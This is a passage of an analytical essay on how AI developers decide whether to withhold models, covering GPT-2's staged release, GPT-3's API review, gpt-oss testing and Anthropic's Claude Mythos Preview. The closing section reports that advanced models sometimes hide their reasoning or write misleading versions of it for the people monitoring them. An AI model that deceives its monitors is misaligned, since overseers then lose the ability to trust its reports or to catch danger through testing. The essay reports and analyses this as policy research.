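However, OpenAI later asked for much stricter rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models. That could also be self-interested, since large companies can get licences more easily. Self-interest could explain almost any position a developer takes, so it is a poor guide to whether the advice was good.

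Clark held the same view after he left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, though that made him no more neutral. In his 2024 newsletter about GPT-2, he wrote that misjudging the timing and scale of the model's misuse had made him distrust policies built on one confident forecast. He also thought governments rarely give up powers, and cited nuclear regulation in the United States as a warning. He therefore opposed licences for developing AI, a worldwide pause and new agencies that would make models harder to release. He thought better measurement would be useful however AI developed, since many policy disputes stem from different assumptions about how fast it is progressing.

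His first reason is convincing for 2019. If Congress had restricted text generators because of GPT-2, it would have acted years before the misuse became common, and probably against the wrong people. The second is weaker, because a government that starts writing rules only when the evidence is clear could be very late. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to come into force, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. Clark had defended the staged release on similar grounds, as early practice. He conceded in 2024 that "significant regulatory actions" might become necessary if AI kept improving as he expected.

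## GPT-3: controlled access and the review of uses

In 2020 Congress had set no rules on what people could build with a language model, so OpenAI wrote its own when it began selling access to GPT-3. GPT-3 works much like GPT-2 but has 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many. OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May with little publicity. On 11 June it announced its first commercial product, an API (application programming interface) that let a customer's program send text to the model and get a continuation back. The model ran on OpenAI's computers, and customers did not receive the weights.

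Cameron, the senior employee who had described the GPT-2 decision, said OpenAI had held the GPT-3 paper back for some months and then released "a really big, dull paper" on purpose. This was the opposite of the press campaign for GPT-2. Robin, from the policy team, saw the API as "following up on some unfinished business from GPT-2".

### Why OpenAI sold access and kept the weights

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering an API instead of publishing the model:

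1. The income would help pay for its research, including its work on safety and policy.
2. GPT-3 was so large that few organisations could run it, and an API would let small businesses use it too.
3. OpenAI could react to misuse by cutting off a customer, but it could not take back published weights.

The second reason is true, since GPT-3's weights take up about 700 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter, against six for GPT-2, which is too much for a home computer. The model's size was a good reason to offer an API, but OpenAI could have released the weights as well. Only the income and the control over misuse depended on keeping them private.

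GPT-3's size helped OpenAI keep control of access to it. Students had copied GPT-2 within months on borrowed hardware, but training GPT-3 took over a hundred times as much computing power.

### Structured access

Toby Shevlane, who had interviewed researchers about GPT-2, named this kind of arrangement "structured access". *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) starts from the fact that a trained model is both a file that people can copy and alter and a tool that they can use. A developer that publishes the weights provides both, but one that runs the model on its own computers can let people use the tool without giving them the file.

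Structured access needs two sets of controls. The first set, use controls, determines who may use the model and for what. Suppose a developer doesn't want anyone to diagnose patients with its language model. It could remove medical text from the training data, or it could simply turn away customers who want to make diagnoses. The second set stops users from getting around the first by altering or rebuilding the model. Anyone who has the weights, for example, could retrain the model on medical text.

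Shevlane classifies the staged release of GPT-2 as selective disclosure rather than structured access, because OpenAI could choose only which information to publish, and no amount of information allows only good uses. A smaller model is worse at everything, including the uses OpenAI wanted to encourage. His other example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose output was often offensive. Microsoft's researchers released it without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users then either couldn't generate any text or found substitute code online and could use the full model.

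| | GPT-2, staged release | GPT-3, API |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI could adjust | The size of the model and the date | Who used the model, for what and how much |
| What it could see of people's use | Public posts and partners' reports | The text going in and coming out |
| When it could change its mind | Only before publishing | At any time |
| Who ended up with the weights | Everyone | OpenAI |

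In 2019, OpenAI gave some of its research partners an interface to GPT-2 instead of the weights. With GPT-3, it extended this approach to paying customers, so someone had to decide what they could use the model for.

### How the review worked

OpenAI first offered the API in a private beta and kept a waiting list for developers until November 2021. Academics also had to wait, because tens of thousands of people applied to a research programme that could initially take very few. Developers with access could experiment, but they needed OpenAI's approval before showing GPT-3's output to more than five people, even if those people were colleagues.

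To get approval, developers filled in a form called the Pre-Launch Review Request. OpenAI asked what the application did, who would use it, how much text a user could enter or receive at once, and what safeguards it had, such as a content filter, a limit on requests or a person who checked the output. Developers also had to send a video of the application at work, with at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input, so reviewers could see how it handled misuse. OpenAI typically replied within two business days with an approval, further questions or a refusal. In *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer asked whether an idea had to be original or compelling and was told that the review was mainly about safety.

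Reviewers paid particular attention to how open-ended an application was. A program that writes any amount of text on any subject is much more useful to a spammer than one that only answers questions about mathematics. Shevlane explains that a developer could restrict GPT-3 in this way without retraining it, by having the program put a few sample questions and answers before whatever the user types. Two of the samples are mathematics questions with correct answers. Another is a question about a presidential election, with the answer that the bot only discusses mathematics. GPT-3 continues the pattern, so it will usually decline other questions about politics too.

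OpenAI's guidelines divided uses into three groups. The examples in the table come from Shevlane, from *Exploring GPT-3*, a handbook for developers, from the change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), and from passages that developers and staff quoted in two forum threads, *Safety guidance* and *Is mention of OpenAI/GPT-3 mandatory for an approved app?*

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Almost always approved | Picking out the keywords in a passage; answering questions from a fixed file of answers |
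| Decided case by case | Some tools for writing social media posts; social chatbots that reliably keep to a few topics |
| Refused | Spam; generators of tweets and Instagram posts; flirtatious or sexual chatbots; applications that make users think a human is writing |

OpenAI also gave developers a content filter to put between the model and their users. The filter estimated how likely a text was to break the rules and blocked it if the estimate was above a threshold. Steven Adler, who joined in December 2020 to manage product safety, said in *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution, that the filter was at first "really, really inaccurate", though it was the best OpenAI had. One of his first projects was to adjust the thresholds, which caught more bad text and made the API easier to use.

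When Adler arrived, OpenAI had rules about applications but no general policy on content. A developer could know that OpenAI allowed a storytelling game without knowing how violent the stories could be. In November 2021, OpenAI published a list of nine prohibited categories of content, including hate, self-harm, political campaigning and malware (OpenAI, 2021). It also banned adult content, because its system couldn't reliably tell harmful material from acceptable material.

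After an application went live, OpenAI could monitor the text passing through the API and end a customer's access. It said it would end access for harassment, radicalisation, spam and astroturfing, and for applications with too few safeguards against misuse by their users.

### What the policy team did and what others did

The policy team had been central to the GPT-2 decision. With the API, much of the work became routine operations, and other people took it over.

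Policy staff worked on GPT-3 before its release. OpenAI's *Dario Amodei Press Statement*, which introduces the people who wrote the GPT-3 paper, lists Sandhini Agarwal as a policy researcher on fairness and bias and Gretchen Krueger as the policy manager, who worked on documenting models. In SuperDataScience's *A.I. Policy at OpenAI*, an interview about the launches of GPT-3, the programming model Codex and the image generator DALL-E, Brundage said that his team tried to understand the models' social impacts, including how people could misuse them and how OpenAI could prevent it.

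Adler worked in a different part of the company, the applied team, which built and sold the product and had about 30 of OpenAI's roughly 180 employees. He reported to Mira Murati. He worked with other teams to decide which uses OpenAI would accept, how to recognise violations and what to do about them. By 2022 the applied group also had a trust and safety team, and OpenAI advertised for specialists to join it and enforce the company's policies.

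The policy team appears to have studied the risks and advised on the rules, and the applied team to have dealt with customers and enforced the rules. The two groups overlapped. Brundage and Krueger wrote OpenAI's main account of the results with Adler and five others. But the people who enforced the limits worked in the part of OpenAI that needed customers, so a conflict of interest is easier to imagine than it was with GPT-2.

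### AI Dungeon

The first serious test of controlled access was AI Dungeon, a game launched in December 2019 by Latitude, a startup in Utah. The player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. Simonite (2021), in *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker*, reports that OpenAI gave Latitude early access to its commercial service in the summer of 2020 and used the game in its marketing. Because players can type anything, the game is about as open-ended as an application can be, and OpenAI obviously knew this when it promoted it.

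In early 2021 it emerged that AI Dungeon players were generating sexual stories about children. OpenAI and Latitude give different accounts of what happened. According to Techdirt, drawing on reporting by Wired, a new monitoring system revealed the stories and OpenAI asked Latitude to act at once. Latitude writes in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that it noticed the stories because players were publishing them, and then approached OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "Content moderation decisions are difficult in some cases, but not this one."

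Latitude agreed that such stories should be banned but objected to the method. It says it had to either build its own filter in a very short time or use OpenAI's, which would have blocked sex and the ordinary violence of fantasy adventures. It built its own, but rushed the work because of the deadline and the risk that OpenAI would shut the game down. Utah Business reports that Latitude began testing the filter on 26 April without telling players. The filter blocked harmless stories and led to wrongful bans. Until August, Latitude's staff also read private stories to check them, which many players considered an invasion of privacy.

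Some of the banned players had not written the offending text. Adler describes what is clearly the same game in an essay reprinted as DT Next's *Moral hazard*, and says the AI sometimes started the sexual scenes. Members of the game's community found unsafe material in the stories Latitude had used for fine-tuning, and Latitude says OpenAI's base model contained some too. OpenAI later admitted that it had regarded GPT-3 as a research project at first, and had filtered toxic text out of the training data less aggressively than it might have.

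Latitude eventually moved to other suppliers. The episode reflects badly on both companies, but the API worked as OpenAI had said it would. Monitoring can reveal misuse that nobody anticipated, and OpenAI could force a change within weeks. OpenAI could have done neither if Latitude had been running its own copy of the model. The drawback was that Latitude, working to OpenAI's deadline, read its customers' private writing.

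### Chatbots

OpenAI also had trouble with chatbots that would talk about anything. Jason Rohrer, a game designer, ran a website called Project December, where customers could create a chatbot with any personality they liked. One man used it to imitate his dead fiancée, and a newspaper article about him in July 2021 made the site famous. OpenAI asked Rohrer to add a filter, restrict what the bots could discuss and monitor conversations for misuse. He refused because he thought the conversations were private and his customers were adults who could decide whom to talk to. OpenAI ended his access that September.

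OpenAI's reasons appear in *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, another thread on its forum. A chatbot could give wrong advice to someone having a medical emergency, encourage a distressed person to hurt themselves, or persuade people to believe harmful things about a group. The developer who had started the thread was not convinced. They thought a character in a game was unlikely to mislead anyone about their health, and suspected that OpenAI had banned flirtatious bots only to avoid bad publicity. The rules had also changed halfway through the development of their application, which made it unacceptable. Another developer took OpenAI's side after repeatedly asking an unfiltered test bot whether it was racist to use a certain word and being told no every time.

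Even the staff were not always clear about the rule. In *Safety guidance*, staff told the developer of an open-ended chatbot called Raven that OpenAI did not allow such bots. When he quoted the guidelines, which said that OpenAI occasionally approved them under very strict conditions, staff replied that the bar would be high. The difference matters to someone deciding whether to spend a year on a product.

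### Why OpenAI dropped prior approval

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022) reviewed the first two years. OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people or groups who were trying to misuse GPT-3, often in ways it had not expected or had not expected to be common. It had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but it also found people using GPT-3 to advertise dubious medical products and act out racist fantasies.

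OpenAI limited how much text an application could generate at a time because human propagandists had written long misleading articles. When it tried longer limits with a few customers, it found that the restriction had made little difference to how often people broke the rules. It came to think that short messages promoting misleading content, which a length limit doesn't prevent, could be the greater danger.

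These findings weaken the case for approving applications in advance, because a reviewer can judge a design, but most of the trouble came from what people did with a product after it was running. OpenAI still required approval for another seven months, though it had ended the waiting list in November 2021 and simplified the review in March 2022. From 25 October 2022, developers could launch as soon as they had submitted a registration form, provided that they followed the policies and attached an identifier to each end user. On 9 November OpenAI dropped registration too.

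According to an explanation from OpenAI that a developer copied into the forum thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, the company would replace registration with automated and manual monitoring. It believed this would be "more effective at preventing misuse while reducing up-front friction for developers".

Both reasons are plausible, and the second is also commercial. Three weeks later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, an open-ended chatbot of the kind it had told Raven's developer it would hardly ever approve. By then OpenAI had improved its models by fine-tuning them to follow instructions and building some of the safety measures into them. Adler thinks better tools explain part of the change. He also saw a change of philosophy, partly because other developers were already allowing similar uses.

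Monitoring has been OpenAI's main method since then. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), programs look for text that may break the rules, human reviewers check the programs' accuracy, and repeat offenders are warned, suspended or banned. In January 2024, OpenAI banned the developer of a bot that imitated presidential candidate Dean Phillips, according to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024). Under the old system, a reviewer might have rejected the bot before any voter talked to it.

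OpenAI still requires prior approval for a few sensitive uses. Its *Usage policies* (2025) required it for national security and intelligence work, and the version in force since 20 November 2026 adds law enforcement and services that give others direct access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Changelog* shows that customers also need separate approval for models trained to find and exploit security flaws. Reviewing only these uses in advance is more sensible than checking every chatbot, because a single bad customer could do great harm with them before anyone noticed.

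### Who should decide what people may build

Many developers disliked the review because it let one company decide what everyone could make with an important technology. OpenAI wrote the rules, interpreted them and changed them when it wanted to.

Shevlane replies that publishing a model gives each person the freedom to use it, but doesn't give the public the kind of power voters have, because nobody gets a say in how others use it. He also doubts that open models mainly help the weak. If anyone can buy handcuffs, the police still benefit most because they have the authority to arrest people. Similarly, an employee can't put the boss under AI surveillance, even if the software is free.

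These are good arguments against assuming that openness is democratic, but they don't make OpenAI's control democratic. Shevlane accepts this and suggests that governments could set the rules on access, or that an independent organisation could host models from many developers and decide who may use them. Neither arrangement existed when OpenAI was reviewing applications, so a developer it refused had no outside body to appeal to.

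The other complaint was that safety had become profitable. Wired's *OpenAI’s Text Generator Is Going Commercial* (2020) summed up OpenAI's new pitch as "Pay us to put it to work in your business." OpenAI had nothing to sell when it withheld GPT-2, but keeping GPT-3's weights private protected both the public and the business. The decision is therefore not evidence of which mattered more to OpenAI.

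The restrictions on customers are better evidence because they cost OpenAI money. It turned away people who wanted to pay, and it pressed a customer it had advertised so hard that the customer feared being shut down. A company interested only in revenue would probably have been less strict, although it would also have wanted to avoid a scandal about child abuse. OpenAI's motives were similarly mixed in March 2026, when it abandoned a plan to offer erotica to verified adults. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reports that staff worried about safety, since OpenAI's system misjudged users' ages more than 10% of the time, and that investors were nervous.

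Competition gave OpenAI a reason to loosen its restrictions. Adler recalls that when another developer allowed a use without a certain safeguard, this counted in favor of OpenAI allowing it too, because the extra harm would be small if people could already get the same thing elsewhere. He saw a danger that every company could apply this reasoning in turn until none of them had the safeguard.

EleutherAI, which Connor Leahy had helped to start, rejected the whole arrangement and set out to build open equivalents. It published models with up to 2.7 billion parameters in March 2021, one with 6 billion in June, and one with 20 billion in February 2022. Its members argued that safety researchers need to look inside language models, and that an API shows only the output. OpenAI could have met part of this objection without publishing the weights. Shevlane proposes that outside researchers send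 the developer a program that analyses the model, and that the developer run it and return the results.

Open models also give people a way around the review. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* points out that once the weights are public, a developer can enforce its terms only by watching for misuse and going to court. But EleutherAI's largest model was about a ninth the size of GPT-3, and no openly downloadable model as large as GPT-3 came out until BLOOM in July 2022, two years after the API. Withholding GPT-2 had kept an equivalent from the public for about six months. OpenAI's rules for GPT-3 had much longer to work, mostly because the model was so expensive to copy.

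### What became of the policy team

At the end of 2020, Jack Clark left OpenAI with Dario Amodei and several others, including two of the GPT-3 paper's three main authors. They founded Anthropic the following year, and Amanda Askell joined them there. Adler had been at OpenAI for about a week when Murati told him the news. He thinks his job would have involved a lot of diplomacy between the two sides if they had stayed, but most of the disagreement had taken place before he arrived. More people left over the next two or three months, and he remembers people wondering whether OpenAI could still build models like GPT-3.

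Adler stresses that he knows the reasons only secondhand. As he understood it, the founders of Anthropic thought OpenAI had started selling AI too early, before it had the technical means to control how people used its models. They did not object to selling AI in general. His description of the filter and the missing content policy gives that view some support. Anthropic later sold access to its own models.

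Brundage stayed and became head of policy research. He writes that his team started OpenAI's external red teaming programme and was responsible for the company's first several system cards, which describe a system's risks, testing and safeguards.

He then led the AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for much more capable AI. In October 2024 he announced that he was leaving, and OpenAI broke up the team. Its economists went to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. The other members joined various teams, and some of their projects went to the Mission Alignment group under Josh Achiam.

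Brundage left partly because OpenAI's restrictions on publishing had become too much for him, but he did not present his departure as a protest. He thought it reasonable for a company to restrict what its staff publish, and had helped write OpenAI's rules. He also wanted to be less biased, and thought people were right to question policy advice from someone whose employer had money at stake. On the question his team had been set up to study, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would disagree.

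## How much evidence should be needed before a model is withheld?

The people who planned the GPT-2 release no longer agree about it. Clark reviewed the decision in 2024, OpenAI gave its own assessment in March 2025, and Brundage objected to OpenAI's assessment within a week. They disagree about how strong the evidence of danger should be before a developer withholds a model, though none of them claims that GPT-2 did serious harm.

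### Three verdicts on 2019

Clark thinks OpenAI foresaw the right misuses but expected them too soon. He cites a saying among financial traders that the market can stay irrational longer than you can stay solvent, meaning that someone can be right about what will happen and still lose by acting too early. He thinks AI forecasters have a poor record on timing, scale and severity, which becomes a serious problem when they use their forecasts to justify policies in the present.

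He also thinks OpenAI did too few experiments, writing that "strong claims demand strong evidence". He considers the study comparing machine-written and real news articles a helpful exception. But that study came out in August 2019, so OpenAI didn't have it when it decided to withhold the model.

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI writes that it used to expect AGI to arrive at a single moment, when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. A developer who believes this can only prepare by practising on weak systems, treating them with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and OpenAI gives GPT-2 as its example. It now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next system safe is to learn from how people use the current one. It calls this iterative deployment.

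*OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Brundage's reply on X. He praised most of OpenAI's post, but said that none of the caution over GPT-2 depended on expecting AGI to arrive in one leap. OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, which he thought foreshadowed iterative deployment. He worried more about the future, because he felt OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which it would keep shipping unless there was "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

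The record mostly supports Brundage about the leap. Clark recalls that OpenAI's staff looked at GPT-2 and also saw all the successors they could build by scaling it up. They expected a series of systems, which is close to what OpenAI says it learned later. Some people at OpenAI may have expected a leap, but the case for staged release didn't depend on one.

OpenAI is right that the release was partly a rehearsal, but people who expect steady progress can want practice too.

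Brundage goes too far when he calls the GPT-2 release "100% consistent" with OpenAI's current approach. OpenAI can now monitor most of its models and cut off access to them, which it couldn't do with GPT-2's published weights. In February 2019 it also hadn't promised to release the larger versions at all.

### Which numbers they disagree about

We can make the disagreement more exact with a simple formula. Withholding a model is worth it if

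$$p\times H\times r > C$$

Here *p* is the chance that people will seriously misuse the model, *H* is the harm if they do, *r* is the share of that harm that a delay would prevent, and *C* is the loss caused by the delay, including whatever people would have learned from using the model.

Take some invented numbers. A developer thinks there is a 10% chance of serious misuse, which would do $50 million of harm. A delay would prevent a fifth of the harm and cost $500,000. The expected benefit of withholding the model is then

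$$0.10\times \$50\text{ million}\times 0.2=\$1\text{ million}$$

This is twice the cost, so the developer should withhold the model. Each row below changes one number and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Argument behind it | Benefit of withholding | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | Withhold |
| *p* falls to 2% | Clark: people mostly waited for better models | $200,000 | $500,000 | Release |
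| *H* falls to $20 million | Clark: the misuse mattered less than he expected | $400,000 | $500,000 | Release |
| *r* falls to 5% | Clark: withholding encouraged copies, and training became cheap | $250,000 | $500,000 | Release |
| *C* rises to $1.5 million | OpenAI: developers learn about safety from deployment | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 | Release |
| *p* counts as zero until someone proves the danger | The rule Brundage objects to | $0 | $500,000 | Release |

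OpenAI also implies that *p* and *H* were low for GPT-2, since it calls its caution outsized. Its distinctive argument is about *C*, but that argument applies poorly to GPT-2. In 2022 OpenAI wrote that deploying its models had taught it far more about misuse than research alone could have. Those lessons came largely from GPT-3, whose traffic OpenAI could monitor. If it had published GPT-2's weights in February 2019, it would have seen very little of what people did with them. Outside researchers would have learned more, and what they lost through the delay is a better reason to think *C* was high.

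Brundage doesn't need a high *p*. His objection is to treating a danger as zero because nobody has proved it. The formula can be rearranged to give the lowest *p* that justifies withholding:

$$p>\frac{C}{H\times r}=\frac{\$0.5\text{ million}}{\$50\text{ million}\times 0.2}=5\%$$

A developer with these numbers should withhold a model that is 90% likely to cause no serious misuse. If the possible harm were ten times as large, a 0.5% chance of serious misuse would reach the threshold.

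This also means that GPT-2's uneventful release is weak evidence against the original decision, since a 10% risk of harm leads to no harm nine times out of ten. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar point in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He writes that critics wanted OpenAI to publish the full model at once, when nobody understood what the effects would be. There turned out to be none, but OpenAI couldn't have known that. He supports iterative deployment only if developers also use it to find out when to stop.

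If the threshold is low, anyone can justify withholding almost anything by imagining a large enough disaster, which is a good reason to take Clark's demand for experiments seriously. An essay on the blog Windows on Theory, *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), similarly recommends restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks over broad ones based on hypothetical risks. By contrast, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that OpenAI's plan for surviving superintelligence relies on unproven assumptions, and that OpenAI should take responsibility for proving them.

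Clark's and Brundage's positions are easier to reconcile than they seem, because a developer can withhold a model while it runs experiments. Suppose the 10% is the average of two values of *p* that seem equally likely, 19% and 1%. Withholding the model without investigating would gain $500,000 on average, after subtracting the cost of the delay. If an experiment revealed the true value, the developer would withhold the model if *p* were 19%, gaining $1.4 million, and release it if *p* were 1%, gaining nothing. The average gain would then be $700,000, so the experiment is worth up to $200,000. Paying a few dozen people to write phishing messages with and without GPT-2 would probably have cost much less.

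### gpt-oss: testing before publishing weights

OpenAI had a chance to do such experiments in advance when it prepared gpt-oss, its first language model since GPT-2 with published weights. In its March 2025 post, it had written that a developer sharing the weights of increasingly capable models should consider how a malicious person could modify them, for instance by fine-tuning.

Before the release that August, OpenAI's researchers tried this themselves by fine-tuning the larger version of gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. OpenAI reported that even this version stayed below "High", the level at which its internal rules require stronger safeguards. In biology it was only slightly ahead of open models that anyone could already download. In the formula, staying below "High" lowers the expected harm, and the small lead over other open models lowers *r*, since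 people could have done nearly as much with another model if gpt-oss had been withheld.

This is much closer to what Clark wanted than the GPT-2 process was. The Middlebury study of fine-tuned GPT-2 came only after OpenAI's first decision. With gpt-oss, OpenAI had the results before it published anything, and it had a defined level to compare them with.

The test had limits, though. OpenAI examined its own model and chose which dangers to look for. Tests of biology and hacking don't measure how useful a model is for romance scams, and someone may find a better way to fine-tune gpt-oss years after its release. If OpenAI learns from use that it missed a danger, it can't take the weights back. It therefore still needs most of its evidence before it releases open weights, whatever it thinks about how AGI will arrive.

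### Claude Mythos Preview: withholding with evidence

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to make generally available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, gives the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws as the main reason. The company's safety policy didn't require the decision, and the company judged that catastrophic risks from the model remained low. Anthropic therefore withheld a model that hadn't reached the company's own threshold for withholding, which is roughly what Brundage thinks a developer should be free to do.

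Anthropic gave access to organisations that could use the model for defence. *Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Its partners were supposed to use the model to repair software, whereas OpenAI's partners in 2019 had studied GPT-2 itself.

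The published evidence was also much stronger. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already fixed in a later version. Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, turned them into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Mythos Preview also found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, including one in OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The search that found it took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000 in total.

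Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working attack the next morning, which bears on the old argument about cheap labour. OpenAI never ran an equivalent test with GPT-2, such as asking someone with no experience of propaganda to run a campaign. A working attack on a computer also needs no audience, whereas most propagandists who used language models turned out to lack one. Evidence of ability is therefore better evidence of danger here than it was for text. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the ability to build complete attacks concerned them most.

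Outsiders couldn't check most of this at first, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and publishing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues instead published hashes, short codes computed from a document that change if the document is changed. Anthropic is to publish each document once the flaw's disclosure process is complete, within 135 days of the report to the software's maintainers, and anyone can then confirm that it matches its hash. Professional reviewers had also checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Anthropic hired the reviewers, but the maintainers who received the reports could judge them independently.

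| | GPT-2, February 2019 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Deceptive text in bulk | Attacks on software |
| Evidence at the announcement | Writing samples and a review generator | Counts of working attacks, compared with an earlier model |
| How outsiders could check it | Read the samples | Wait for the flaws and match the hashes |
| What defenders could do with the delay | Build detectors and warn people | Repair the flaws |

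Critics brought up GPT-2 anyway. When surprisetalk reposted the 2019 Slate article on Hacker News, one commenter wanted a compilation of such "classic OpenAI moments" and complained that AI companies had been overhyping their models for years. One forum comment is weak evidence of what most people thought, but the argument deserves an answer. A false alarm is a good reason to trust a developer's word less next time. It matters much less when the developer publishes results that others can verify, and in this case the false alarm came from a different company.

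A better objection concerns *r*. While Anthropic was still withholding Mythos Preview, OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggested that GPT-5.5 was only slightly worse than Mythos Preview at carrying out a cyberattack, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. As with GPT-2, a rival had shortened the delay. But every flaw that Anthropic's partners repaired in the meantime stays repaired, so even a short delay could prevent some harm. The possible harm was also large. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that a major attack on most of the company's partners could affect more than 100 million people.

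Anthropic then reduced *C* by releasing its next model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that blocked risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had those safeguards lifted and went only to a few trusted partners. Most customers could therefore use the model without waiting. OpenAI had no such option with GPT-2. The method works only if the safeguards hold and Anthropic keeps control of the weights.

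Governments have also begun to make these decisions. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that a government directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to both models, and that the White House then asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, which was to come out in stages. David Sacks warned that restricting access endangered America's position in the AI race. This is another argument about *C*, based on harm to the country rather than to researchers.

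OpenAI's practice has moved towards Brundage's view. In August 2026 it slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Waiting until a danger can be ruled out puts the burden of proof on release. By September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach the critical level. It planned to release the model broadly but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This is consistent with OpenAI's 2025 post, which mentions limiting some models to trusted users. OpenAI had also said in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the risks came to outweigh the benefits.

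### Models that staff doubt anyone can release

On 24 November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some wanted to keep future models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Mills had more than two dozen sources, all unnamed. Their accounts are enough to show a real dispute, but they don't show how many of the companies' thousands of employees share the fear, or which test results those employees have in mind.

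The employees' reasons differ from the ones OpenAI gave in 2019. GPT-2 did nothing until a person used it, so withholding it prevented the harm. The employees worry that the new models themselves are hard to control. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and unreleased models had already caused serious security incidents. If half the expected harm would come from the model's behaviour inside the company, withholding the model from the public can prevent at most the other half, however long the delay.

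Evidence is also harder to get. According to Mills' sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. A good test result is reassuring only if a dangerous model would probably have failed the test. Clark's demand for more experiments assumes the experiments work, which was a safe assumption with GPT-2.

For dangers of this kind, a developer needs its evidence before its staff start using the model. Anthropic tried this for the first time with Mythos Preview, spending 24 hours reviewing the model's behaviour before making it widely available inside the company, in case it damaged internal systems. The model passed, and staff began using it on 24 February. Anthropic later reported that using the model had revealed problems in the company's safety processes.
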